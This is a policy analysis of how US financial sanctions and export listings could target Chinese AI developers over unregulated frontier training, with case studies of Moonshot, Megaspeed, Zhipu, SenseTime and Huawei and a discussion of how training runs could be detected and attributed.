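Congress could write a similar statute for unregulated training, with penalties for investors who knowingly finance a forbidden run. The MiraclePlus case gives some idea of how far the effects would spread. The firm has also backed SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers, and the robotics company AgiBot. Neither is blocked unless blocked parties own at least half of it, and an early-stage investor is unlikely to own that much. But if either company listed in Hong Kong, Americans couldn't buy MiraclePlus's shares in it, and an American bank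 would have to freeze any dividend the company paid to MiraclePlus.

Without a new statute, OFAC would need the president to declare a new national emergency and issue an executive order. If a foreign developer's model broke into an American hospital's computers, for example, OFAC might instead use the existing sanctions on malicious cyber activity. But it would have to show that the developer was responsible for the attack, and the sanctions would come too late to prevent the harm.

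### Sanctions on the banks

The most severe option is to threaten foreign banks. Since December 2023 the Treasury has been able to cut a foreign bank off from American correspondent accounts for handling significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base. The President could make the same threat in an order on AI developers, using IEEPA's power over transfers between banks, or Congress could make it in a statute.

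OFAC can also block companies that help a sanctioned party, if the sanctions order allows it. In May 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on Yushita Shanghai, a Chinese trading company that it accused of helping an Iranian agency obtain weapons. Under a similar provision, a data centre that kept renting chips to a blocked developer could lose its own access to dollars.

A bank with a large international business would probably drop the developer at once, because one laboratory's account is worth far less than access to dollars. But a bank that does no international business can ignore the threat of losing that access. For example, the Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over its dealings with Iran, but the bank kept handling Iranian payments.

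| Measure | What it stops | What the government would need to use it for unregulated training |
|---|---|---|
| Investment limits | Many American investments in private developers | For China, a Treasury rule that exempts developers with equivalent safety rules, if the statute allows it; for most other countries, an act of Congress |
| Securities ban | American purchases of listed shares and bonds | An amended executive order and probably a new emergency |
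| Blocking | Almost all dealings with Americans or through American banks | A new emergency and order, or a statute like the one on trade secrets |
| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks' dealings with the developer | The same, plus an express penalty for the banks |

### How exposed the developers are

MiniMax and Zhipu published their accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot and DeepSeek haven't published comparable ones, so outsiders depend on press reports. The table describes the companies' position at about the start of 2026, and some of it may have changed.

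| Developer | Sales abroad | Main backers | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 70% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 | Alibaba, Tencent and foreign funds, including Abu Dhabi's | Hong Kong |
| Zhipu | A small share; most customers are in mainland China | Chinese technology companies and state funds, with some Saudi money | Hong Kong |
| Moonshot | More than half of recent revenue, according to Chinese press reports | Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese venture capital firms | Private |
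| DeepSeek | Unknown; it sells cheap online access worldwide | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Private |

Blocking would hurt MiniMax most. Its best-known products, the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, depend on foreign subscribers who pay through cards and app stores. Its revenue for those nine months was about $53 million, of which a little over 70%, or roughly $38 million, came from abroad. But MiniMax spends much more than it earns, with an adjusted loss of about $186 million for the same period, and the share sale raised about $620 million. Losing access to foreign investors could therefore do more damage than losing foreign customers. The securities ban would exclude only American investors, although international funds that market themselves to Americans might sell too.

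Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 but still sold shares a year later. It earned most of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own systems, and those customers mostly pay in yuan. Under blocking sanctions, it would lose some foreign business and investors, but it would be in serious difficulty only if Chinese banks also refused to deal with it, which secondary sanctions are intended to bring about.

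Moonshot, the company that prompted Washington's sanctions threat in July, has no public shares, so the securities ban would matter only when it tried to list. Limits on private investment affect it more, but its biggest backers are Chinese. It is most vulnerable to blocking sanctions because it rents computing abroad and sells to customers there. Blocking could make it hard to pay for chips and collect from customers.

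DeepSeek looks least exposed. It has no American investors, so investment limits wouldn't reduce its funding. Blocking would deprive it of foreign customers and access to American services, but it has relied on money from High-Flyer and is moving to Huawei processors. High-Flyer might be the better target if it holds assets abroad, though blocking a hedge fund for financing a training run would extend the trade-secrets precedent considerably.

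The financial measures are therefore strongest against MiniMax and Moonshot, which sell internationally, and weakest against developers that rely on Chinese funding and customers. Their effect on a developer has little to do with how careless it is about safety.

### Open weights and the exemption for information

IEEPA doesn't let the President directly or indirectly regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers commercial dealings and materials in any format. Congress had materials such as books, films and news in mind, but the wording may also protect published model weights.

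The most relevant rulings concern TikTok. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA to stop American companies from carrying the app in their stores, hosting its data or using its code. Three TikTok creators sued. The government argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses, but a federal judge in Pennsylvania found that the restrictions at least indirectly regulated informational materials, according to Midpage's *Marland v. Trump*. In December Judge Carl Nichols in Washington also blocked the restrictions. ASIL Insights (2021) quotes his finding that the government wanted to stop data going to China and propaganda coming in, both of which the exemption covers. Both rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court decided the question before President Biden withdrew the order in 2021.

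A published weights file is a long list of numbers that anyone can copy, so an American who downloads one for free has a good argument that the exemption protects the download. The government could answer that weights are more like a machine than a book, because people run them to write software or operate computers. No court has decided the question.

OFAC's rules for several sanctions programmes do not exempt material that doesn't yet exist when the parties make their deal. A chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks, so OFAC could ban chatbot subscriptions without restricting finished model weights. A court might still find that the ban indirectly restricts the flow of information, as courts did in the TikTok cases.

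Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a separate statute, as it did in 2024 when it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose American distribution. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The First Amendment would still limit what Congress could do about open weights.

### Van Loon and code that nobody controls

The other obstacle comes from a case about Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to make it hard to trace. OFAC blocked the service in 2022. Part of it consisted of immutable smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can change or delete.

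In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the Tornado Cash programs (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). IEEPA lets the government block property, and the court held that property must be capable of being owned. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* explains that the court also refused to defer to OFAC's broader definition. The court found that the programs weren't contracts, because they had no counterparty, or services, because they involved no human effort.

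The ruling binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it doesn't protect programs that someone can still change, as Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) points out. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

Open weights resemble those programs in that the developer can't recall them once thousands of people have copies. But a developer usually publishes weights under a licence and may claim copyright in them, so there is a possible owner and a counterparty. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, and if it doesn't, users have a much stronger argument under *Van Loon*.

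The argument from *Van Loon* is also stronger for a copy on an American's own computer than for the developer's page on Hugging Face. The developer controls that page and can replace its files, and Hugging Face provides a service by hosting it.

| What an American does after OFAC blocks the developer | Probable legal position | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Runs weights downloaded earlier | Probably lawful | Nothing on weights |
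| Downloads published weights for free | Probably lawful if weights are informational materials | Nothing on weights |
| Hosts the developer's page and new releases | Doubtful | Nothing on weights; the TikTok rulings help the host |
| Pays for the developer's chatbot | Probably unlawful without a licence | Nothing on chatbots |
| Commissions a custom model | Unlawful without a licence | Nothing on custom models |

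Many companies would stop using a blocked developer's weights anyway, since the legal risk could easily outweigh the savings. The government can also discourage their use without IEEPA. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including tools built on its open-source code. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) predicts that the order will deter companies that want government contracts from using these products. The department acted because of the risk that data would reach China, but a safety rule for federal purchases could discourage use in the same way.

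Sanctions could still reduce a developer's income from online access and support, and so make its next training run harder to fund.

### The cost to both sides

Blocking MiniMax or Moonshot alone would cost the American economy very little. American customers would lose access to some cheap models, and a few investors would lose money. There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of blocking a single AI laboratory.

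Much larger sums are at stake for the companies behind AI developers than for the developers themselves. In January 2021 the first Trump administration considered adding Alibaba and Tencent, then worth more than $1.3 trillion together, to the securities ban, but dropped the idea after the Treasury objected. In April 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that a complete financial split could force American investors to sell about $800 billion of Chinese shares, while Chinese investors might sell $1.7 trillion of American shares and bonds. A ban on one or two companies would cause a small fraction of those sales.

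The best-known estimate for sanctions on banks comes from the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group. In 2023 they found that if the G7 countries sanctioned China's largest banks during a crisis over Taiwan, at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows would be at immediate risk of disruption. Actual losses could be much smaller, since this figure is the total value of the transactions at risk. But the damage would fall on exporters, manufacturers and lenders in every country that trades with China.

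Beijing would therefore have good reason to doubt a threat to cut off Bank of China for keeping DeepSeek's account. Washington could more plausibly threaten a small regional bank, but DeepSeek could then move its account to a bigger one.

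## Finding the training run and proving who is behind it

Before the government lists a developer for unregulated training, it has to show that a run above the threshold took place, that this developer controlled it, and that the required safeguards were missing. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe" these things, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial. A weak case would still be a problem, because other governments would be slow to help and a developer that did nothing wrong would have no conduct to change to get off the list.

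### Evidence of a large run

Chip sales are the obvious place to start, because Nvidia knows how many processors it has sold and to whom, and BIS can ask for its records. Investigators can use these records to work out the largest training run a buyer could carry out, but not whether it did so. A company with 32,500 H100s could use them for three months to train a model with 10^26 operations, or to answer customers' questions with an existing model. Nvidia's records also list smuggled chips under the wrong buyer and don't include Huawei's processors.

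In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, but a developer can spread one training run across many buildings.

The operator of a data centre that rents out computing knows more than the chip seller, including how many processors a customer uses and for how long. But the customer may be a reseller, and the operator doesn't see what the same customer rents elsewhere. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants a reporting system that identifies who is carrying out large training runs and what they are doing. The Biden administration proposed such customer checks in 2024, but the Trump administration has made no progress on them, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato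 Claude Fable?*.

High electricity use suggests that a data centre is busy, but doesn't show what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be hard to tell training from other work, even with sensors inside the building, if a well-resourced state were trying to hide the training. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors more, but a developer that refuses inspections won't grant it.

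If the developer publishes the model, outsiders can estimate how much computing went into it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) of data. Suppose a published model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. If the developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the run took about

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

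If the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Treasury's current threshold of 10^25 for banning investment. Training on fewer tokens could have kept it below. Anyone can work out the number of parameters from the published files, but the files don't record the number of tokens. Unless the developer discloses that number, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the run exceeded the threshold. They can't make even this estimate for an unreleased model.

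That leaves intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the connections between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

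Intelligence gathering is the only method that Baker and colleagues say a country may be able to carry out alone. A spy agency might obtain the training logs, which would be far better evidence than chip sales. But the US government might be unwilling to share the logs, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence gathering would be. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements.

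Washington could also require Nvidia to build location reporting into the chips it exports. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and investigators can't tell from a chip's location what it is training.

Both papers are mainly about countries that have agreed to let others check on them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements, but only with some participation from the countries they monitor, and most of the methods need years of research. A listing for unregulated training would often target a developer whose government had refused to take part.

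The penalty could also make evidence scarcer. Developers now announce the size of their models partly as advertising, and many would stop if doing so could put them on the Entity List. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few big data centres while training is unrestricted, and covertly if governments prohibit it.

### Evidence of who was in charge

Suppose a Singapore company rents chips in Malaysia and trains a model for a laboratory in Beijing. The chip seller's records list the Malaysian data centre, and the data centre's records list the Singapore company. To connect the run to the laboratory, investigators need a witness, or a contract, a payment or messages between the laboratory and the Singapore company. The Treasury may be able to trace the payment if it went through a New York bank.

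Much of this investigation is unnecessary if the laboratory releases the model under its own name. Developers compete for customers and staff, so they rarely hide that they built a successful model. It is much harder to prove who controls a model that stays inside a company or a ministry, and the sanctioning government may worry most about such models.

### Evidence that safeguards were missing

If a developer publishes no safety report, outsiders can't tell whether it did no testing or tested the model thoroughly and kept the results confidential.

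Testing the finished model helps only a little in determining whether the developer followed the rules. A published model that readily gives instructions for making a nerve agent has poor safeguards, but its developer may still have completed every required assessment. If the model refuses, the developer may have assessed nothing before training and added the refusals afterwards. Scher and Thiergart also consider the science of testing models too immature to establish many important properties.

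Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear non-proliferation. Baker and colleagues point out that governments can presume a party is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate with checks, or make the refusal itself a breach. An AI law could do the same by requiring every developer above the threshold to submit a safety assessment before training starts. BIS would write to any developer that hadn't submitted one and give it 30 days to reply. If no assessment arrived, BIS could prove that breach with its letter and its own records showing that it had received nothing, although it would still need evidence of the training run.

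A developer may refuse for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or obeying an order from Beijing not to answer. OpenAI would presumably turn away inspectors from the Chinese government too. So a refusal is good evidence that a developer broke the procedure but much weaker evidence that it was careless. It would be stronger evidence of carelessness if the US government let the developer choose an auditor from a third country, because the developer would then have fewer good reasons to refuse.

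### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model so far, and it ranked behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on several benchmarks, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

Five days later Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their makers, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot by name. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) gives his main claims:

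- Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3.
- It built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.
- It acquired servers containing GB300s, Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies.
- It also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

Having access to the chips doesn't prove that Moonshot trained K3 on them. Using the chips in Thailand may also have been legal, because BIS didn't restrict most remote rentals until November.

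Kratsios presented no specific evidence, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*. Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" from American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury didn't explain what these were.

Independent researchers doubted that distilling Fable could explain K3. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect the data, train a model and release it within two weeks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation mostly transfers a model's style. In his view, matching Fable takes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and doing that through another company's online service would be too slow and expensive.

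According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. The Business Times reports that the company told a Chinese newspaper K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Neither Xia nor the company addressed the GB300s in these replies.

The two-week count starts too late because it runs from 1 July, when Anthropic restored access to Fable after the Commerce directive. Anthropic first launched the model on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out, although Fable was unavailable for part of that time. Moonshot almost certainly couldn't have trained a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable's answers in 37 days, but it could have used some of them to refine a model it had already pretrained. The dates are therefore a good argument against the claim that K3 is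 essentially a copy of Fable, but not against the claim that Moonshot used Fable at all.

Some evidence also supports the government's side. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Anthropic's Claude in a significant share of its answers. This fits with distillation, but it doesn't show which Claude model Moonshot used, and a model can also learn to give such answers from text on the open web. Anthropic had better evidence about its earlier models. In February it attributed to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges made through fake accounts. It had linked accounts to Chinese laboratories through internet addresses and other metadata.

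Anthropic could collect this evidence because the exchanges took place on its own servers. A training run in China would leave no such records with an American company, so it would be harder to prove than the distillation, for which the government itself has published little evidence. None of Kratsios's claims concerned missing safety tests.

By late November, Moonshot did not appear to have been designated. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that BIS had opened an inquiry into whether Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through unofficial channels. But BIS added nobody to the Entity List from October 2025 until 23 November 2026, and the companies it listed that day didn't include Moonshot. Moonshot also wasn't among the five Chinese entities that Washington sanctioned in October over Google's trade secrets.

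Moonshot released another model, K3.1 Pro, in October and charged a third less for it than for K3, but it lost computing power the following month. Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026) reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia after BIS announced its remote-access rule, although Moonshot hasn't confirmed this publicly. The rule applies to Moonshot because of where it is based, so BIS didn't have to prove anything Kratsios had said.

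### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed rented out computing power from Nvidia hardware it owned, and Alibaba was among its customers. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through affiliates between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected signs that chips might be being diverted. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

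BIS could have listed Megaspeed at that point but waited another 17 months. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban (RedState, *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal*, 2026). If he is right, the delay let Megaspeed acquire more of the hardware that worried investigators.

American officials also disagreed about who was behind the company. Some suspected that Chinese intelligence had recruited Huang. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, and China called the accusation groundless.

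On 13 November 2026 Bessent complained publicly that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and said "Commerce has the pen". Ten days later BIS listed Megaspeed, five related companies and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, with a presumption of denial for licence applications.

BIS relied on the "significant risk" part of the listing standard and didn't claim to have caught Apex smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* says it is unclear what findings led to Apex's listing.

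The known connection is financial. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power in South-east Asia, secured by some of their assets. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* attributes this to an unnamed person, who called such prepayments common in the industry. The large prepayment shows that Apex wanted a great deal of computing power, but not whether it moved any chips or what Alibaba trained on them.

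Alibaba insists that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, which, if true, wouldn't rule out future diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to inventory its processors. A reliable inventory could be strong evidence that the company hasn't diverted chips, but it wouldn't show what customers had used them for. MSFusion, one of the listed Malaysian companies, denies any ownership link with Megaspeed, according to Global Times. In mid-November the Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

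BIS could apply the "significant risk" standard to AI training in the same way. For example, it could list a laboratory that had bought 40,000 processors, announced a much larger model and refused a safety assessment, without waiting for proof that training had started. The laboratory couldn't clear itself by showing that it had never broken the rules before.

### From conduct to penalty

The Google trade-secrets case, which led to October's sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan and its alleged backers, took longer than Megaspeed's. Ding Linwei copied Google files to his own account between May 2022 and April 2023, and American authorities arrested him in March 2024, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that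 a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges after his conviction. The government had unusually good evidence because Google had the network records and Ding could be tried in an American court.

| Case | Earlier dates | Penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google trade secrets | Copying ended in April 2023; arrest in March 2024 | Sanctions on 19 October 2026 | 42 months after the copying, 31 after the arrest |
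| Megaspeed | Investigation opened in 2024; site visit in June 2025 | Listing on 23 November 2026 | 17 months after the visit |
| Moonshot | K3 released on 16 July 2026; accusation on 22 July | None by late November | More than 4 months after release |

A large training run takes about three months. A developer could have completed five in a row between the visit to Megaspeed and the listing. Moonshot released K2, K2.5, K3 and K3.1 Pro in that time.

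A determined government could act faster. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) explains that the Megaspeed entries took effect as soon as the rule opened for public inspection, before its formal publication. If Bessent is right about the four agencies, they were satisfied with the evidence long before BIS acted. The administration had also held back listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, so at least part of the delay was probably political.

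But even a fast listing would probably come too late for the run that prompted it. Suppose an intelligence agency notices a 90-day run on day 30, analysts take 30 days to identify the developer, and the committee uses its full 30 days to vote. BIS would list the developer on the day the run ended. Listing it a month earlier wouldn't stop it from using the chips it already had. To act in time, the government would have to respond to something that happens before training starts, such as a large chip order, a rental contract or a missed deadline for a safety assessment.

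## What happened to Chinese technology firms that were listed

A listing that comes too late to stop one training run could still slow down the next. The United States has restricted several large Chinese technology companies since 2018, with very different results. ZTE stopped operating within weeks and accepted American monitors. Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker, never began mass production. Huawei lost more than a quarter of its revenue in a year and then recovered. SenseTime and Zhipu, the two AI developers in the group, kept raising money and releasing models. Washington didn't penalise any of the five over AI safety, so their cases are better evidence of how much damage these measures do than of whether a safety listing would work.

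### Zhipu

On 16 January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, and nine related companies. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), they advanced China's "military modernization" through AI research. BIS reviews licence applications for all ten with a presumption of denial. Zhipu said in a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025) that the listing would not materially affect its business, and promised to keep to "the highest safety standards". Zhipu had signed international safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, as had OpenAI and Anthropic, but these did not prevent BIS from listing it on military grounds.

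Country-wide rules already limited Zhipu's access to the best Nvidia chips, as TechCentral (2025) pointed out at the time.

One change in Zhipu's accounts is consistent with the listing having had an effect. In 2024 Zhipu leased much of its computing equipment and had capital spending of 462 million yuan. In 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service, and capital spending fell to 75 million yuan, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. A supplier would need a licence to lease Zhipu an American server, but could generally sell it time on the same server without one. Zhipu attributes the switch to its fast-growing demand for computing. It also told investors before its share sale that it hadn't relied on any goods subject to American export rules. If that is true, the listing gave it little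 reason to switch.

Zhipu kept releasing models. GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* gives the newer model 40 billion parameters in use for each token and 28.5 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took about

6 × 4 × 10^10 × 2.85 × 10^13 ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations.

The same calculation for GLM-4.5 gives about 4.4 × 10^24, so Zhipu increased the compute for its largest pretraining run by roughly half after BIS listed it. GLM-5 is still at less than a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

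By mid-2026 an updated version, GLM-5.2, scored 81 on a test of command-line work, against 85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 74 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all Huawei silicon*. (Z.ai is Zhipu's international brand.)

### The chips Zhipu reports using

Zhipu has trained at least one model on Huawei hardware. In January 2026 it announced that its image generator, GLM-Image, had completed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that Zhipu also used Huawei's servers and MindSpore software.

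The language models matter more, but the evidence that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) trained them on Chinese chips is weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu claims to have trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B processors, with no Nvidia chips at any stage. Hugging Face describes the all-Huawei account of GLM-5 as a report that Zhipu hadn't confirmed. The company's annual results discuss domestic chips in connection with inference (running a finished model), but don't say that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on them.

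The figure of 100,000 chips also looks odd. An Ascend 910B can perform roughly 320 trillion operations a second, and at 30% of that rate, 100,000 of them would finish GLM-5's pretraining in about eight days. At a price reported in 2024 of about 120,000 yuan each, they would cost 12 billion yuan, nearly four times Zhipu's entire research and development spending in 2025. Zhipu could have rented them, or used them for many other runs and experiments. But 10,000 of the chips could have done the pretraining in less than three months, so Zhipu may well have trained GLM-5 on Huawei hardware even if the 100,000 figure is wrong.

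Replacement chips haven't given Zhipu all the computing power it wants. The company reported that demand had exceeded supply since February 2026. It raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% that month, and by March it was charging 83% more for API access to its models than at the end of 2025. Zhipu blames the shortage on a surge in the use of AI agents. The listing may have made the shortage worse by leaving Zhipu with fewer suppliers, but the accounts don't separate the two causes.

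### Zhipu's customers and investors

Zhipu's revenue rose from 312 million yuan in 2024 to 724 million in 2025. It reached 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Mo and Baptista's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. The company still lost 2 billion yuan in those six months, so it depends on investors to pay for training.

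Zhipu's main source of revenue has also changed. In the first half of 2025, about 85% of revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* shows that 86% came from online access a year later. Revenue from installing general-purpose models had fallen by more than half. This change probably makes Zhipu more vulnerable to blocking sanctions than it was when it sold its shares.

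An Entity List designation doesn't prohibit investment in a company. Zhipu's earlier backers included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group, according to Digitimes. Zhipu initially prepared to sell shares on the mainland. By July 2025 it was considering Hong Kong instead and hoped to raise about $300 million, according to people familiar with the plan cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025). It listed there on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and eventually raised about HK$5 billion (roughly $640 million).

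Eleven cornerstone investors, who agree to buy before a sale opens, took nearly 70% of the shares Zhipu offered. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that they included Taikang Life Insurance and other Chinese institutions. Zhipu excluded American buyers. Its notice to the exchange, filed under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, refers to American securities law and the Treasury's outbound investment rule, but not to the Entity List.

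In July 2026 Zhipu returned to investors to raise about $4 billion, offering new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, around 14 times the January price. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) took the terms from a document seen by Reuters. Lee's *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* reports that the company also plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. Investors evidently didn't expect the Entity List designation to ruin the company.

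There is no public sign that Zhipu changed its conduct. It rejected the accusation of military work from the start, and the BIS notice included no conditions for removal. In the same notice, BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations from an existing entry, citing mainly its wish for closer energy cooperation with India. The notice would give a Chinese laboratory little reason to think that better safety tests would get it off the list.

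### Comparing Zhipu with unlisted developers

MiniMax is a convenient comparison for Zhipu because it also sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but BIS hasn't put it on the Entity List. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that MiniMax's revenue rose 283% to $116.6 million in the first half of the year, which implies about $30 million a year earlier. Zhipu, which is on the list, overtook it over the same period, with revenue rising from about $28 million to $142 million.

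DeepSeek and Moonshot can be compared with Zhipu only on their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many total parameters as Zhipu's GLM-5, which has 744 billion. Moonshot could rent Nvidia chips abroad while Zhipu was working with Huawei. But DeepSeek, which was not listed, was also moving to Huawei's processors, so Zhipu's listing can't be the whole reason for its choice of chips.

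This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of being listed. BIS didn't pick Zhipu at random, and a company it suspects of helping the military may also find it easier to get state money and government customers. The unlisted companies faced much the same chip restrictions. DeepSeek may have behaved like a listed company, since officials had approved adding it to the Entity List and its suppliers could expect the entry to appear. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that a company could lose a fifth of its potential sales and still report very strong growth. Until November 2026, Zhipu could also rent computing power abroad on much the same terms as its rivals.

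The comparison shows that a large Chinese laboratory can still train competitive models after nearly two years on the Entity List, but not how much further Zhipu would have got without the listing.

### SenseTime

BIS added SenseTime to the Entity List in October 2019, along with 27 other Chinese organisations, mostly police bodies, over repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime sold facial recognition, and the American government objected to how the authorities used such technology. The company denied wrongdoing.

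The Entity List entry named SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary, and SenseTime later told investors that the restrictions didn't apply to the rest of the group. That was a fair reading of the older standard for affiliates. In April 2023 the company said its computing platform had 27,000 graphics processors, the chips most developers use for training. It didn't say who had bought them or when, but the listing hadn't stopped the group from assembling a large cluster.

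The Treasury applied its securities ban to SenseTime's parent company on 10 December 2021, days before a planned Hong Kong share sale worth up to $767 million. SenseTime postponed the sale, rewrote its prospectus and relaunched the sale a week later. It raised about $740 million and began trading on 30 December. Cornerstone investors, including state-backed Chinese funds, bought $512 million of the shares, or about 69%.

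The ban delayed SenseTime's share offering by about two weeks and cut off most of its access to American investors. It may also have lowered the offer price, which was at the bottom of the advertised range, though technology shares were falling in Hong Kong at the time.

SenseTime's revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, then rose to 3.8 billion in 2024. Its "smart city" business, which sold surveillance and traffic systems to local governments, shrank by about half in 2022. By 2024, generative AI made up more than 60% of the company's revenue.

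This decline does not show that SenseTime changed its conduct, and neither penalty clearly caused it to give anything up. SenseTime attributed the decline largely to the pandemic. Local governments were also short of money, and the whole industry turned to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. SenseTime had already sold its stake in a Xinjiang surveillance venture in April 2019, six months before BIS listed it.

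### Huawei

BIS listed Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019, a few months after American prosecutors accused the company of deceiving banks about its business in Iran. Huawei makes phones, network equipment and chips, and is now the main domestic supplier of AI processors to Chinese laboratories.

Huawei's listing alone did little damage in its first year. The Commerce Department issued temporary licences so that existing phones and networks would keep working. Huawei had stockpiled parts, and suppliers could still send it many chips made outside the United States. Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, which hurt sales in Europe, but Chinese customers were not using those apps.

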